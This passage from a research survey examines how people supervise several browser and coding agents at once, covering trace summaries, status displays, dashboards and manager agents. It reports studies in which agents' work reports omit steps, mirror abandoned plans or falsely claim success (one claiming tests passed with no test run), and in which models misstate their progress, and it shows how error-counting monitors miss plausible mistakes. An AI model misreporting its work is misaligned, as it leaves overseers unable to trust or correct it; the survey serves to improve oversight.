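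The green ticks may be part of the reason, because the researchers marked requirements as met based on the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a condition as met, the display still showed a tick. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident". A real product could easily have the same problem. If the benefits agent misreads the payslip, a checklist based on its trace will still show a tick beside "income matches payslip".

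Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the whole task in the browser, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake, so everyday accuracy could well be lower than in the study.

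### Long traces and reasonable-looking summaries

Reading an agent's whole trace is slow because most of it has no bearing on the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 web-agent runs step by step. The average run had 12.3 steps, but only 3.1 of them contained anything needed to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

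A summary removes this clutter, but it can also remove the error. Suppose the flight agent opened the airline's site, searched for flights to Lisbon, sorted them by price and booked the cheapest. If it entered the 15th instead of the 14th, that description is still true and the process still looks sensible. To find the mistake, the supervisor has to look at one field on one page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues faced this dilemma. Enough detail to expose an error is too much to read, but a short summary encourages people to judge the result by the approach.

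Agents' own summaries can also leave out most of what they did. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary single-session coding rather than parallel work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in thousands of real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions, though some omission is unavoidable in a summary. Reports on sessions that later needed human correction were only slightly less complete than other reports, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign that a session needs correction.

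When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although the log contained no test run. A supervisor who approved the plan may take a matching report as confirmation that the agent followed it. The study covered only coding agents, so it is unknown whether browser agents' reports have the same problem.

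Another approach is to take people directly to the evidence. HANSEL, a tool built by Zhang, Hwang and Nam, picks out the pages an answer depends on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and searches in place. It highlights the relevant parts and lets the user correct a wrong search location on the page. In a test, 14 people checked one finished run at a time. Those who reached the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary display of source links and steps.

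Accuracy again improved much less than speed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people reached the right one in 67.9% of cases with HANSEL and 60.7% without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly.

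*PageGuide* (2026) had more encouraging results when it tested a browser extension that marks the evidence for an AI's answer on the web page. With 92 users, accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and average checking time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. People checked correct answers faster but took about as long as before on incorrect ones. The study was much larger than the others, but the tasks were short, and some involved following instructions on a page instead of checking an agent's work. Highlighting probably helps most when the answer depends on one visible fact. It would help a supervisor compare an income figure with a payslip, but would do less to reveal a cheaper washing machine on a site the agent never visited.

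### Coming back to several finished runs

Checking gets harder when several runs are waiting. At the average pace with the redesigned Magentic-UI interface, checking four runs takes about 15 minutes. If two of the four results are wrong and the supervisor catches errors at the rate seen in that study, they will probably find one and accept the other. This estimate assumes that booking and form-filling are about as hard to check as research questions, which nobody has tested. A supervisor who wants to finish sooner has to rely more on summaries, and therefore on whether each process looks reasonable.

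The person also lacks the context they would have had from watching. In the multitasking study, some participants found it easy to pick up a running task again from its summaries, but others did not. One said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back." Two people suggested a short summary of each task's current state, and others asked for more visual help. In the later study of summary displays, two participants suggested an animated replay.

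Errors found late are also harder to fix. Four participants in the multitasking study wanted to go back to the step with the error, change it and let the agent continue from there. A tool for coding agents in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) offers something similar. Users can fork a trace, which means starting a new branch of the run from an earlier step. One user saw from the trace that an agent had finished its research but failed to produce the web page he wanted, and that it needed permission to save files. Forking suits work that consists of files. A browser agent can repeat a flight search in the same way, but going back to an earlier step does not cancel a ticket it has bought or withdraw a form it has submitted.

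Some errors do not appear in any single trace. For example, a flight agent and a hotel agent may each meet all their requirements even though the hotel booking starts a day before the flight lands. The supervisor has to compare the runs to notice this, but both of the later Magentic-UI studies and the HANSEL test had people judge each run separately. No study has yet compared how well people check one finished run with how well they check several. The only evidence that more runs make checking worse is therefore the time it takes and what participants said about returning to a task.

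### When the user's idea of a correct result changes

Better models will make fewer of these mistakes. The redesign study used GPT-5, and the much better models of late 2026 already misread pages less often. But for some of the disputed results, the correct answer depended on the person, so these were not mistakes of the same kind.

The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed and wanted to handle it in different ways, by using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. All three are sensible readings of the same request. In the recipe task, one participant saw that the agent had found five of the six relevant recipes and called this "probably good enough". Others changed what they wanted during the run by adding dishes once they had seen the menu, asking for a different format or, in one case, turning a failed restaurant order into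 a comparison of several vendors.

Agents settle such questions by default, and the defaults can be arbitrary. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists them all on one page. For the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere. In each case it chose the assumption that took the least work. AssistantBench's answers contain similar assumptions. Its answer to a question about shipping prices assumes that the parcel is not going to a home address, since a home address would require ticking another box. A high benchmark score can therefore be partly due to the agent's defaults matching the benchmark's.

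Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that human review will probably remain important even as models improve. The argument for review is stronger for preferences than for facts, because people cannot answer an agent's questions about options they haven't seen yet. Someone who asked for the cheapest washing machine may see the finished list and realise that delivery by Friday matters more to them. Agents could still ask more questions at the start, and participants in the multitasking study said they would welcome this, especially if the questions came together in one interruption.

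A list of assumptions is most useful for showing the supervisor which decisions the agent made on their behalf, even though it did not help people catch more errors. Several participants in the redesign study disagreed with the assumptions they saw and wanted to change them and have the agent redo the work. The study's interface did not allow this because it displayed only finished runs.

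## Status signals for agents running in the background

If the supervisor checks an agent only after its run has finished, the agent may already have paid for the wrong dinner. To stop it in time, the supervisor has to notice trouble during the run, often while doing something else. An agent runs in the foreground while the user watches it, and in the background while the user does other things. An ambient display is small, always visible and meant to be read at a glance during other work. A simple example would be a coloured dot for each running agent.

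The main experiment on such displays used one computer-use agent alongside another task. Nobody seems to have tested them with several web agents.

### The cost of looking

Without a status display, people have to check on agents themselves. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three people experienced with computer-use agents. Twelve of the 18 said they turned to other tasks during long runs. Some kept switching back to check the AI's progress because the tools gave few signs of it.

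Each look at a background agent interrupts the user's other work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 office workers for two weeks. When an email or message alert drew people away, they spent nearly 10 minutes on the switch on average, and then another 10 to 15 minutes getting back to focused work. A quick look at an agent should take much less time, since people who opened their email also wrote replies and drifted into other programs. But *Measuring the After Effects of Disruption on Task Performance* (2017) found that even interruptions of 30 seconds to 2 minutes made people worse at reading comprehension, visual search and monitoring.

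Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner to a task when its window was still mostly visible. This supports using a small display in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's status without covering the user's work.

### How Sidekick signals trouble

Sidekick, a prototype by Chang and colleagues, keeps a small window on top of the user's other windows. It shows a screenshot, a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, and a colour. The agent is a separate program, and Sidekick only reports on it and pauses it when necessary.

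After each action, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) compares the screenshots from before and after. It judges whether the new screen matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. If nothing has changed, or the wrong thing has, the action counts as an error. The colour depends on how many errors have occurred in a row:

| Consecutive errors | Colour | Agent |
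|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Green | Continues |
| 4–6 | Yellow | Continues |
| 7–8 | Orange | Continues |
| 9 | Red | Sidekick pauses it |

One successful action ends the sequence. Chang and colleagues based the thresholds on the errors they saw while developing the prototype. The aim is for the agent to recover from small problems by itself and call the user only when it seems unable to.

When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick replays what they missed. A voice describes the completed actions while matching screenshots appear with clicks and typing marked. The agent stays paused during the replay. Afterwards, colours on the screen distinguish recent changes from older ones. If the user keeps watching, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each action on the screen as it happens.

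The replay has a precedent in Iqbal and Horvitz's study, where some people pressed undo repeatedly to remind themselves what they had last done. Iqbal and Horvitz suggested that software could play back recent actions instead. According to research summarised in *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026), noticeable cues help people resume a task faster. But a returning supervisor needs to find out what the agent changed, not remember their own work, and a replay may be a slow way to do that. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes suspected that instant replay appeals to people mainly because it is familiar and realistic.

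### Arithmetic beside a spreadsheet agent

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people, who each played a teaching assistant with an arithmetic assignment due. The participants solved two-digit sums in a browser while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had three columns of 16 entries, and the researchers told the agent to put two random errors in each column.

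A correct sum earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 12, and a blank scored nothing, so correcting an error was worth 15 points. If the agent filled all three columns and nobody corrected anything, the spreadsheet would score 54 out of a possible 144.

Each person completed eight sessions of eight minutes. In the first and last they did both tasks alone. In between, they worked twice with each of three displays:

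- an ordinary chat window with the agent's messages
- the chat plus "peripheral text", a small window with short summaries and a colour that never changed
- the chat plus all of Sidekick's features

| Average per session | Alone | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
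| Switches to the agent | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat, a statistically significant difference. How often and how long they looked at the agent did not differ significantly, so they seem to have caught more errors without watching more. Their visits were shorter with Sidekick, which may be a real time saving that the study was too small to confirm.

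Sidekick's lead over chat in total score was only marginally significant (p = 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Its 20-point lead on the spreadsheet was significant, but subtracting the spreadsheet scores from the totals suggests that people scored about 64 on the sums with Sidekick and 69 with chat. That difference was not significant, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the display did not disrupt the main task. A small negative effect remains possible, though, and a 5-point drop would cancel about a quarter of the spreadsheet gain. One participant who preferred the plain chat said of Sidekick, "Too many things going on split my attention."

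Peripheral text was the only display that did not score significantly higher than working alone. Its unchanging colour was probably part of the reason. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine", and another could not read the text while calculating. A display that always looks normal may be worse than none, because people without a display at least know they have to check.

The arithmetic task probably made switching unusually easy. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reasoned that the best moment to interrupt someone is between tasks, when they aren't concentrating on either one. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, tested a similar idea by showing news pop-ups to 16 people who were editing text, summarising videos or searching the web. People found the pop-ups 56% less annoying at the predicted best moments, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, than at the predicted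 worst ones. Someone doing two-digit sums reaches such a moment every few seconds, much more often than someone writing a report. Sidekick changes colour regardless of what the user is doing.

### Wrong entries that look right

Sidekick's colours probably did not reveal most of the planted errors, because the display turns yellow after four errors in a row and each column contained only two. Even so, 21 of the 30 participants said that the colours clearly showed the agent's state and helped them step in on time. One explanation is that the colours exposed the agent's unplanned failures, such as getting stuck, while the summaries, screenshots and replay helped people find the planted errors. The experiment tested all the features together, so its results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

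The benefits form shows why a single plausible error is hard for this kind of check to flag. Suppose the agent misreads £1,350 on a payslip as £1,850. Its subgoal is now to enter £1,850, so when the screen shows that number in the right field, the action counts as a success. Even if the vision-language model caught the mistake by looking back at the payslip, the count would rise only to one, the display would stay green, and the next correct field would reset the count to zero.

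Scattered errors have the same effect. If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of actions before four failures in a row is

(1 − p⁴) / (p⁴(1 − p)).

For an agent that gets one action in five wrong, this comes to 780 actions. The web-agent runs that Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined averaged 12.3 steps, so such an agent's status would almost always stay green to the end. Real failures are less scattered, because an agent that cannot close a pop-up tends to keep clicking on it. The counter is well suited to detecting an agent stuck in this way.

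It also doesn't reflect how serious an error would be. The price-comparison agent could turn red because of a cookie banner while the dinner agent pays for the wrong dish with one successful click. Lower thresholds would catch some errors sooner but cause more false alarms, and they would not help when the check counts the wrong action as a success.

### Waits too short for other work

Sidekick is for people who have something else to do while the agent works. In many runs, the user waits only a minute or two before the agent needs them again. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents daily and found that these users could not predict how long the waits would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour." Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but mostly found its trace hard to follow.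 Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven reported using their phones or social media.

Pu and colleagues built a prototype called Sidecar to give users more reason to stay while an agent works. Sidecar is a second chat beside the agent's own, with access to everything the agent has written so far. The user can ask it questions and draft the next instruction there, but Sidecar cannot change the agent's work. Below the chat, Sidecar lists decisions the agent made without being asked, along with ideas worth exploring. If the agent is building an app for planning shared meals, Sidecar might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. The text changes quietly in place, and no new suggestions appear while the user is typing to the agent.

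Sixteen people tried two tasks of about 15 minutes each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web tools, so the evidence covers people working with one video or coding agent, not browser agents. The study recorded 119 waits, with a median length of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
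| Share of waiting time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" (median, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| Progress on the task during waits (median, 1–7) | 2 | 5 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |
| Understanding what the AI was doing (median, 1–7) | 4.5 | 5 |
| Noticing choices they had not asked for (median, 1–7) | 5 | 6 |

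Sidecar kept people on the task, but they found the work more demanding. Part of the effort went into relating its suggestions to what the agent was doing. One participant described a "loop" in which one suggestion led to another before they had finished with the first.

The last two rows matter most for supervision, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people who stay with an agent understand it better. Self-ratings from 16 people could easily miss a real improvement, though, and six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them realised during the run that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the result.

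Pu and colleagues also argue that leaving an agent running differs from an ordinary interruption. Someone who stops writing to answer an email can usually forget about the document until they return to it. An agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so the person has to keep both tasks in mind, which Pu and colleagues call divided monitoring. One participant said of working without Sidecar, "you're constantly checking — your vigilance is everywhere."

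### Designing for a few seconds of attention

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses background tasks that may run for hours while the user gives them only seconds at a time. It proposes three kinds of brief visit. The user can delegate by stating or changing a goal in words, adjust the task with a control such as a pause button, or check its progress. All three draw on a stored record of the task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history, which should let the user return to a task without rereading a conversation.

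The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with the task's status and main control. The labels fade after three seconds if nothing needs attention and become solid again when the user points at them. An agent's question stays at the edge of the screen until the user reads or dismisses it, and it doesn't move the cursor out of the document the user is writing.

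The paper reports no user study. Its examples are playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, looking up a software project's popularity and comparing share prices. Mistakes in these tasks usually do little harm. With a benefits form, a faded label could give the same false sense of security as the unchanging colour in the Sidekick experiment. Jin and colleagues say that an interface should show when the agent cannot tell what state a task is in. That would help with a frozen page, but not with an undetected error such as a misread payslip.

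### Four displays at once

The calculations below extend the single-agent results to four agents. They are reasoning, not a finding from any experiment.

Multiplying the averages in the Sidekick study gives about 108 seconds spent looking at the agent in each eight-minute session, or 22% of the time. Four agents given the same attention would take up 90% of the session, leaving about 50 seconds for arithmetic, and a visit would start roughly every 10 seconds. With the ordinary chat, visits to four agents would take more than 11 minutes, which is longer than the session. Even three agents with Sidekick would take 67% of the time, before counting the person's own work. That is close to the 70% level above which operators in earlier studies performed worse.

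People would presumably cope by looking less often. The experiment's heavy penalty for wrong entries also encouraged checking, and many everyday tasks need less checking. But people who look less often depend more on the colours. If each of the four displays shows a warning 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will show a warning 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

The colours also give little help in choosing which agent to attend to. If the price-comparison agent is orange and the dinner agent is green but about to pay, the supervisor will probably go to the wrong one. The replay pauses only the agent under review, while the others keep working. If each replay lasts 30 seconds, catching up on all four agents takes two minutes, and by then the first has been working unwatched for 90 seconds. Spoken updates from four agents would have to take turns or talk over each other.

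Questions can also collide. Jin and colleagues point out that individually reasonable requests may arrive together or interrupt the user one after another. Grouping them reduces interruptions but could delay an urgent request, while prioritising one task makes the others easy to overlook. Adamczyk and Bailey's results support holding a question until the person reaches a natural break, but a request to confirm the dinner payment may need an answer sooner if the restaurant is about to close.

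Sidecar keeps people with their agent, which becomes less useful as the number of agents grows, because attending to one takes time from the others. Four participants in the Sidecar study already ran several agents at once in their own work. Pu and colleagues suggest that a future version could cover all of a user's agents and focus on the runs that most need attention. Chang and colleagues propose replacing separate displays with a combined one, whose colours could also mark conflicts between agents. Such a display might flag mismatched flight and hotel dates, which a user could miss when looking at four separate green windows.

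## Overviews and manager agents for several sessions

Programmers who run several coding agents at once already arrange their windows into rough combined displays. In June 2026, a study for ParallelPilot, a prototype for supervising such agents, interviewed 14 developers about how they did this. They typically ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. Their agents worked on code, not web pages, but keeping track of several runs is much the same in both cases.

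Ten of the 14 arranged their sessions so they could see them all at a glance. Five of those ten split their main screen among two to four sessions, which made the windows too small to read closely. Two others stacked their terminals and watched the spinner that shows an agent is working. The other four of the 14 gave each agent a whole screen and switched between them.

People usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but people still missed these most often. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer only when they happened to return to its window. In the fan-out formula, this is waiting time caused by inattention, which was also the largest source of delay in the drone experiment. People also forgot their own instructions, and seven kept written notes on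 what each session had done.

### ParallelPilot's plan, log and dashboard

ParallelPilot starts with a planning view. The developer pastes in a list of tickets, short descriptions of wanted changes, and a language model looks for links between them. One ticket may need another's result, or two tickets may change the same file. The view shows these links as a graph and proposes a timeline in which linked tickets run one after another and the rest run in parallel. The default is three agents, a number that came from the interviews, and the developer can change the plan. Each agent then works in its own folder.

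A run log keeps three versions of every session: the raw record, a longer summary of decisions and progress, and a one-line update. The dashboard uses the one-line updates and shows each ticket as a card in one of three columns, for finished, current and upcoming work. Cards for running agents are blue. A language model reads the logs, and if an agent has been inactive for a long time, has hit an error or is waiting for input, its card turns yellow and blinks. When an agent reports that it has finished, its card turns green but moves to the finished column only after the developer has checked the result.

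This ranks the sessions only roughly. Blinking cards, and the stars the planner puts on tickets that are holding up others, show the developer where to look first. But if two cards blink at once, the developer has to choose between them. As with Chang and colleagues' Sidekick, there might also be no warning before an agent makes a wrong payment.

In August 2026, sixteen developers used ParallelPilot for one small project and their ordinary coding assistant for another. Each project had six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets changed the same file, and another two had to run in order.

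| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt they were switching context instead of progressing (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
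| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and the most agents people ran at once rose by about one. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the last two. People noticed far more often that an agent needed them, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting it.

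The interviews afterwards suggest why. Going through the sessions by hand was tedious, but it reminded people what each agent was doing. With the dashboard, they knew which agent to check but less about what it was doing. One participant described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. Nine of the 16 participants thought the output was equally easy to verify with either setup.

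The researchers confirmed that each completed ticket had a matching change in the code, but participants did not have to review that code. The 63% is therefore a gain in work delivered, and how much of the extra work was correct is unknown. The gain may also have come more from the planner than from the dashboard. People who reported the biggest improvements in planning tended to gain the most throughput, with a rank correlation of 0.62, while better monitoring had no significant link to throughput. With only 16 participants, this is weak evidence. The peak of 3.25 agents probably also reflects the default of three, so it is not a measured limit on what one person can supervise.

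### What carries over from code to web pages

Code is unusually easy to divide up. *CoAgent* (2026), a study of agents that share data, describes the common approach of giving each agent its own copy and merging the copies at the end, but notes that much live data, such as a company's working database, cannot be copied like this. The same is true of an airline's remaining seats and a shop's stock. Even with code, separate copies don't prevent every conflict. In a case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), one agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text.

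Giving each web agent its own tab provides little separation. *TrEnv-X* (2025), a system for running many agents cheaply, lets ten agents share one browser, each with its own set of tabs but no added isolation. Tabs in the same browser normally share sign-ins. Running agents on separate virtual machines doesn't keep them apart either if they sign in to the same account.

Suppose the price-comparison agent puts a washing machine in a shop's basket to see the delivery charge. Another agent, signed in to the same account to order printer ink, then checks out and buys both. Each agent acted reasonably, and each trace would look fine by itself. Qian points out more generally that the same action on a website can have different consequences depending on who is signed in, what happened earlier in the session and what other services have changed since.

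Code also comes with tests that a developer can run after every change. No such test exists for a hotel booking.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse on the web than in code, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has learned, which software can always discard, from what it has changed in the outside world, which may be only partly reversible. Looking up fares, for example, changes nothing that would need undoing. For actions that do have effects, *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes those that a second action can offset, such as a mistaken message that a later one withdraws, from those that nothing can undo, such as a completed payment.

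An undo button may not fully reverse an agent's action. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), restoring an earlier state requires a record of that state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so and protection for any later work. A hotel booking, for example, may be hard to undo because the free cancellation period has ended and another agent has already bought a flight to match the dates.

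The planning view is probably the part of ParallelPilot most worth adapting for web agents, but it would have to detect shared accounts, baskets and budgets instead of shared files. It could then delay the ink order until the price comparison had finished. Alerts for unanswered questions and stalled agents should also work, since they depend little on what the agent is doing. A throughput gain of the same size is much less likely, because the original gain came from short tickets in separate folders, and nobody had to check the results.

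### Orca, a browser that shows many live pages

ParallelPilot replaces the work with cards, whereas the browser in *Orca* (Jiang and Xia, 2026) keeps it in view by placing live web pages side by side on a large canvas that the user can zoom and rearrange. About nine pages fit on a 14-inch screen at a size that people can still read and use.

In Orca, the user can select several pages and start an agent on each. Every agent has a coloured cursor that moves over its page, and a bar underneath shows the agent's goal and buttons to pause or remove it. The user can click an agent's cursor to instruct the agent or take over. Orca can also pull the same detail out of every page, such as each hotel's distance from the airport, and keep it readable however far the user zooms out. A side panel summarises the selected pages and can show the status of each booking.

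Eight people aged 21 to 27 tried Orca for about an hour, including 15 minutes on a task of their own. They used several web agents at once, but the study did not compare Orca with another browser, and it collected opinions and observations, not error rates.

All eight agreed that Orca helped them explore more. Three agreed that it let them monitor and control agents effectively, three were neutral and two disagreed. One thought it was easy to keep track of several agents "as long as it's less than 10", while another felt overwhelmed "when more than 3 or 4" were active. A third found the moving cursors distracting and preferred not to see them as long as the agents did the job correctly. These are first impressions of a new tool, but they suggest that a person can still follow only a limited number of agents, even when every page is visible.

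The canvas helped when people were looking at the right part of it. One participant saw an agent trying to add an unwanted item to a grocery order, removed the agent and finished the step by hand. The same person later zoomed in on one page to take over, then zoomed out and was surprised that many other agents had finished in the meantime. Jiang and Xia saw no obvious errors here, but the participant would have missed a purchase on one of those pages. They suggest pausing agents that are out of view, especially before potentially dangerous actions, or marking their activity at the edge of the screen.

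Orca can also undo an operation across several pages at once. One participant used this when a search for flights on nearby dates went wrong, and then sent an agent to each page to try again.

### Letting a manager agent keep the overview

In Zhou's OrchVis proposal, a manager agent provides the overview. For example, when a user describes a trip to San Francisco, the manager turns the request into a tree of goals, with flight, hotel and itinerary at the top. The user can edit the goals and their conditions before anything runs. The manager then assigns the work to subagents. The screen shows progress towards each goal but hides the assignments unless the user asks to see them.

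A separate component called a verifier checks the results against the conditions. Some conditions are hard, meaning the result must meet them, and others are soft preferences. For each goal, the verifier reports whether the goal has been achieved, along with a score:

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

λ sets how much preferences count. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a flight request has four hard conditions and two preferences. A flight that meets three of the hard conditions and both preferences scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a flight that meets all four hard conditions and neither preference scores only 1. Ranking by this score alone would put the unacceptable flight first, so the interface also has to show whether each flight meets all the hard conditions.

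When two goals conflict, such as when a flight lands too late for an evening show, OrchVis highlights both and opens a panel with possible fixes and their likely effects. It pauses the affected work while the other agents continue.

The argument for a manager is that the user's effort no longer has to grow with every agent, but this depends on who checks the work. In the earlier benefits-form example, the user spent 2 minutes answering questions and 10 minutes checking the result, so four such tasks take 48 minutes of the user's time. If a manager handles the questions and needs only 3 minutes of the user's time in total, but the user still checks every result, the four tasks take 43 minutes. The user saves much more time only by accepting the manager's account of the results, which reduces the total to 3 minutes.

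That account may be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. If each of four subagents independently had a 37% chance of sending such a report, the manager would have an 84% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.63⁴). Browser agents may report more or less accurately than coding agents. A manager that summarizes these reports also makes false claims harder for the user to trace.

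Managers can also answer before every subtask has finished. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) examined GPT-5 agents that answered hard research questions from the live web. When the manager gave its final answer, about one in eight of the subtasks it had assigned had not returned a result. Answers were correct 81.6% of the time when every subtask had finished normally and 64.1% of the time when at least one had failed. Harder questions probably caused some of the failures and some of the wrong answers, so the missing results may not explain the whole gap. A user who reads only the final answer cannot tell whether any subtasks failed unless the manager mentions it.

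Progress reports during a run can also misstate how far an agent has got. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked models handling simulated customer-service cases to state which stage they had reached. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 were right in at most 11.5% of mid-task checks, usually because they named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task, once the researchers ignored a formatting fault, but recognised a finished task only 48% of the time. Missing a finished task is safer than falsely reporting success when a user is supervising, since the user only has to check again. A manager agent, however, could repeat the task, for example by ordering the same dinner twice.

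One remedy is to rely less on agents' own reports. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a status server to which each agent sends a regular signal. A crashed agent cannot report its own crash, so the server marks an agent as unreachable if its signals stop. The server can also detect an agent that is running without making progress, and a warning from an operator or a safety check overrides the agent's own status. The protocol is a first draft and covers only the agents' status, not the accuracy of their work.

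A manager agent can also inspect the work itself. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows long-running agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Its manager breaks a task into conditions, looks for evidence of them in the agent's record and files, and sends the agent back if something is missing. In a test that required 15 files, a single audit of this kind raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78% and a larger model's from 92% to 98%. The scoring checked only whether the files existed, so the results don't show whether the audit also made their contents more accurate.

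The AgentGUI dashboard made records of agents' runs easier for people to search. Eight users took 90 seconds on average to answer a question about a run, compared with 145 seconds in an existing dashboard, and were right more often. The study used finished research runs and did not test whether users could steer several live agents.

OrchVis lets users open the hidden levels and see what the subagents did, which partly answers the objection. But users might not look, since some Magentic-UI users looked further only when the output seemed wrong. Without a user study, it's unclear whether a manager would help people catch more conflicts or just lead them to accept more results.

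### How well current agents manage a changing workload

Manager agents can also manage poorly. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), manager agents built on GPT-5 struggled to finish the work, keep to time and respect constraints across 20 simulated projects. AOS-Bench, a benchmark from October 2026, tests newer models.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each system a stream of command-line tasks, such as building software and processing data. New tasks arrived while the system was still working on earlier ones, and it had to decide when to start them and whether to use subagents. All the work shared one computer with limited memory. The medium workload had 10 tasks and a 150-minute limit, and the heavy one had 20 tasks and a 240-minute limit. For comparison, the same systems did each task by itself.

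The scores below are averages out of 100, with partial credit for some tasks.

| Model | Medium, tasks alone | Medium, stream | Heavy, tasks alone | Heavy, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.5 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 35.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 44.4 |

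Every system lost at least 13 points on the heavy workload. Performance on single tasks poorly predicted performance on the medium workload. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on separate tasks but 14 points apart on the medium workload. All five systems still completed more work per minute than they would have by doing the tasks one at a time.

Most of the loss on the heavy workload came from tasks that a system never started, left unfinished or completed only after using too much memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro never started 48% of the heavy tasks, while Claude Opus 5 started all of them. The same system could also perform very differently between runs. In three identical runs of 30 tasks each, Kimi K3 completed 30, 6 and 30. A user who saw the first result would have no reason to expect the second, so an overview should show which tasks no agent has started as well as the progress of those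 that are running.

A simple rule worked about as well as the agent's own management. With GLM-5.3, a program that always kept two tasks running scored 2.7 points higher than the agent on the medium workload and 1.6 points lower on the heavy one. Giving the agent extra advice on managing the work raised its score on the medium workload but lowered it by 5.2 points on the heavy one, even though the agent took on more tasks. A person with four errands might therefore do nearly as well with a fixed limit on how many agents run at once, and could predict what was happening much more easily.

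These models are a generation behind the best of December 2026, which may well manage better. The differences between the benchmark's tasks and web errands matter more than the exact scores. Computer memory was a major constraint in AOS-Bench, whereas web agents are more likely to be held up by a shared account or an unanswered question. All the tasks counted equally, and none had a deadline or depended on another, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a manager would stop the dinner payment before dealing with the benefits form.

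## Where checks are placed: whole plans, single actions or risky moments

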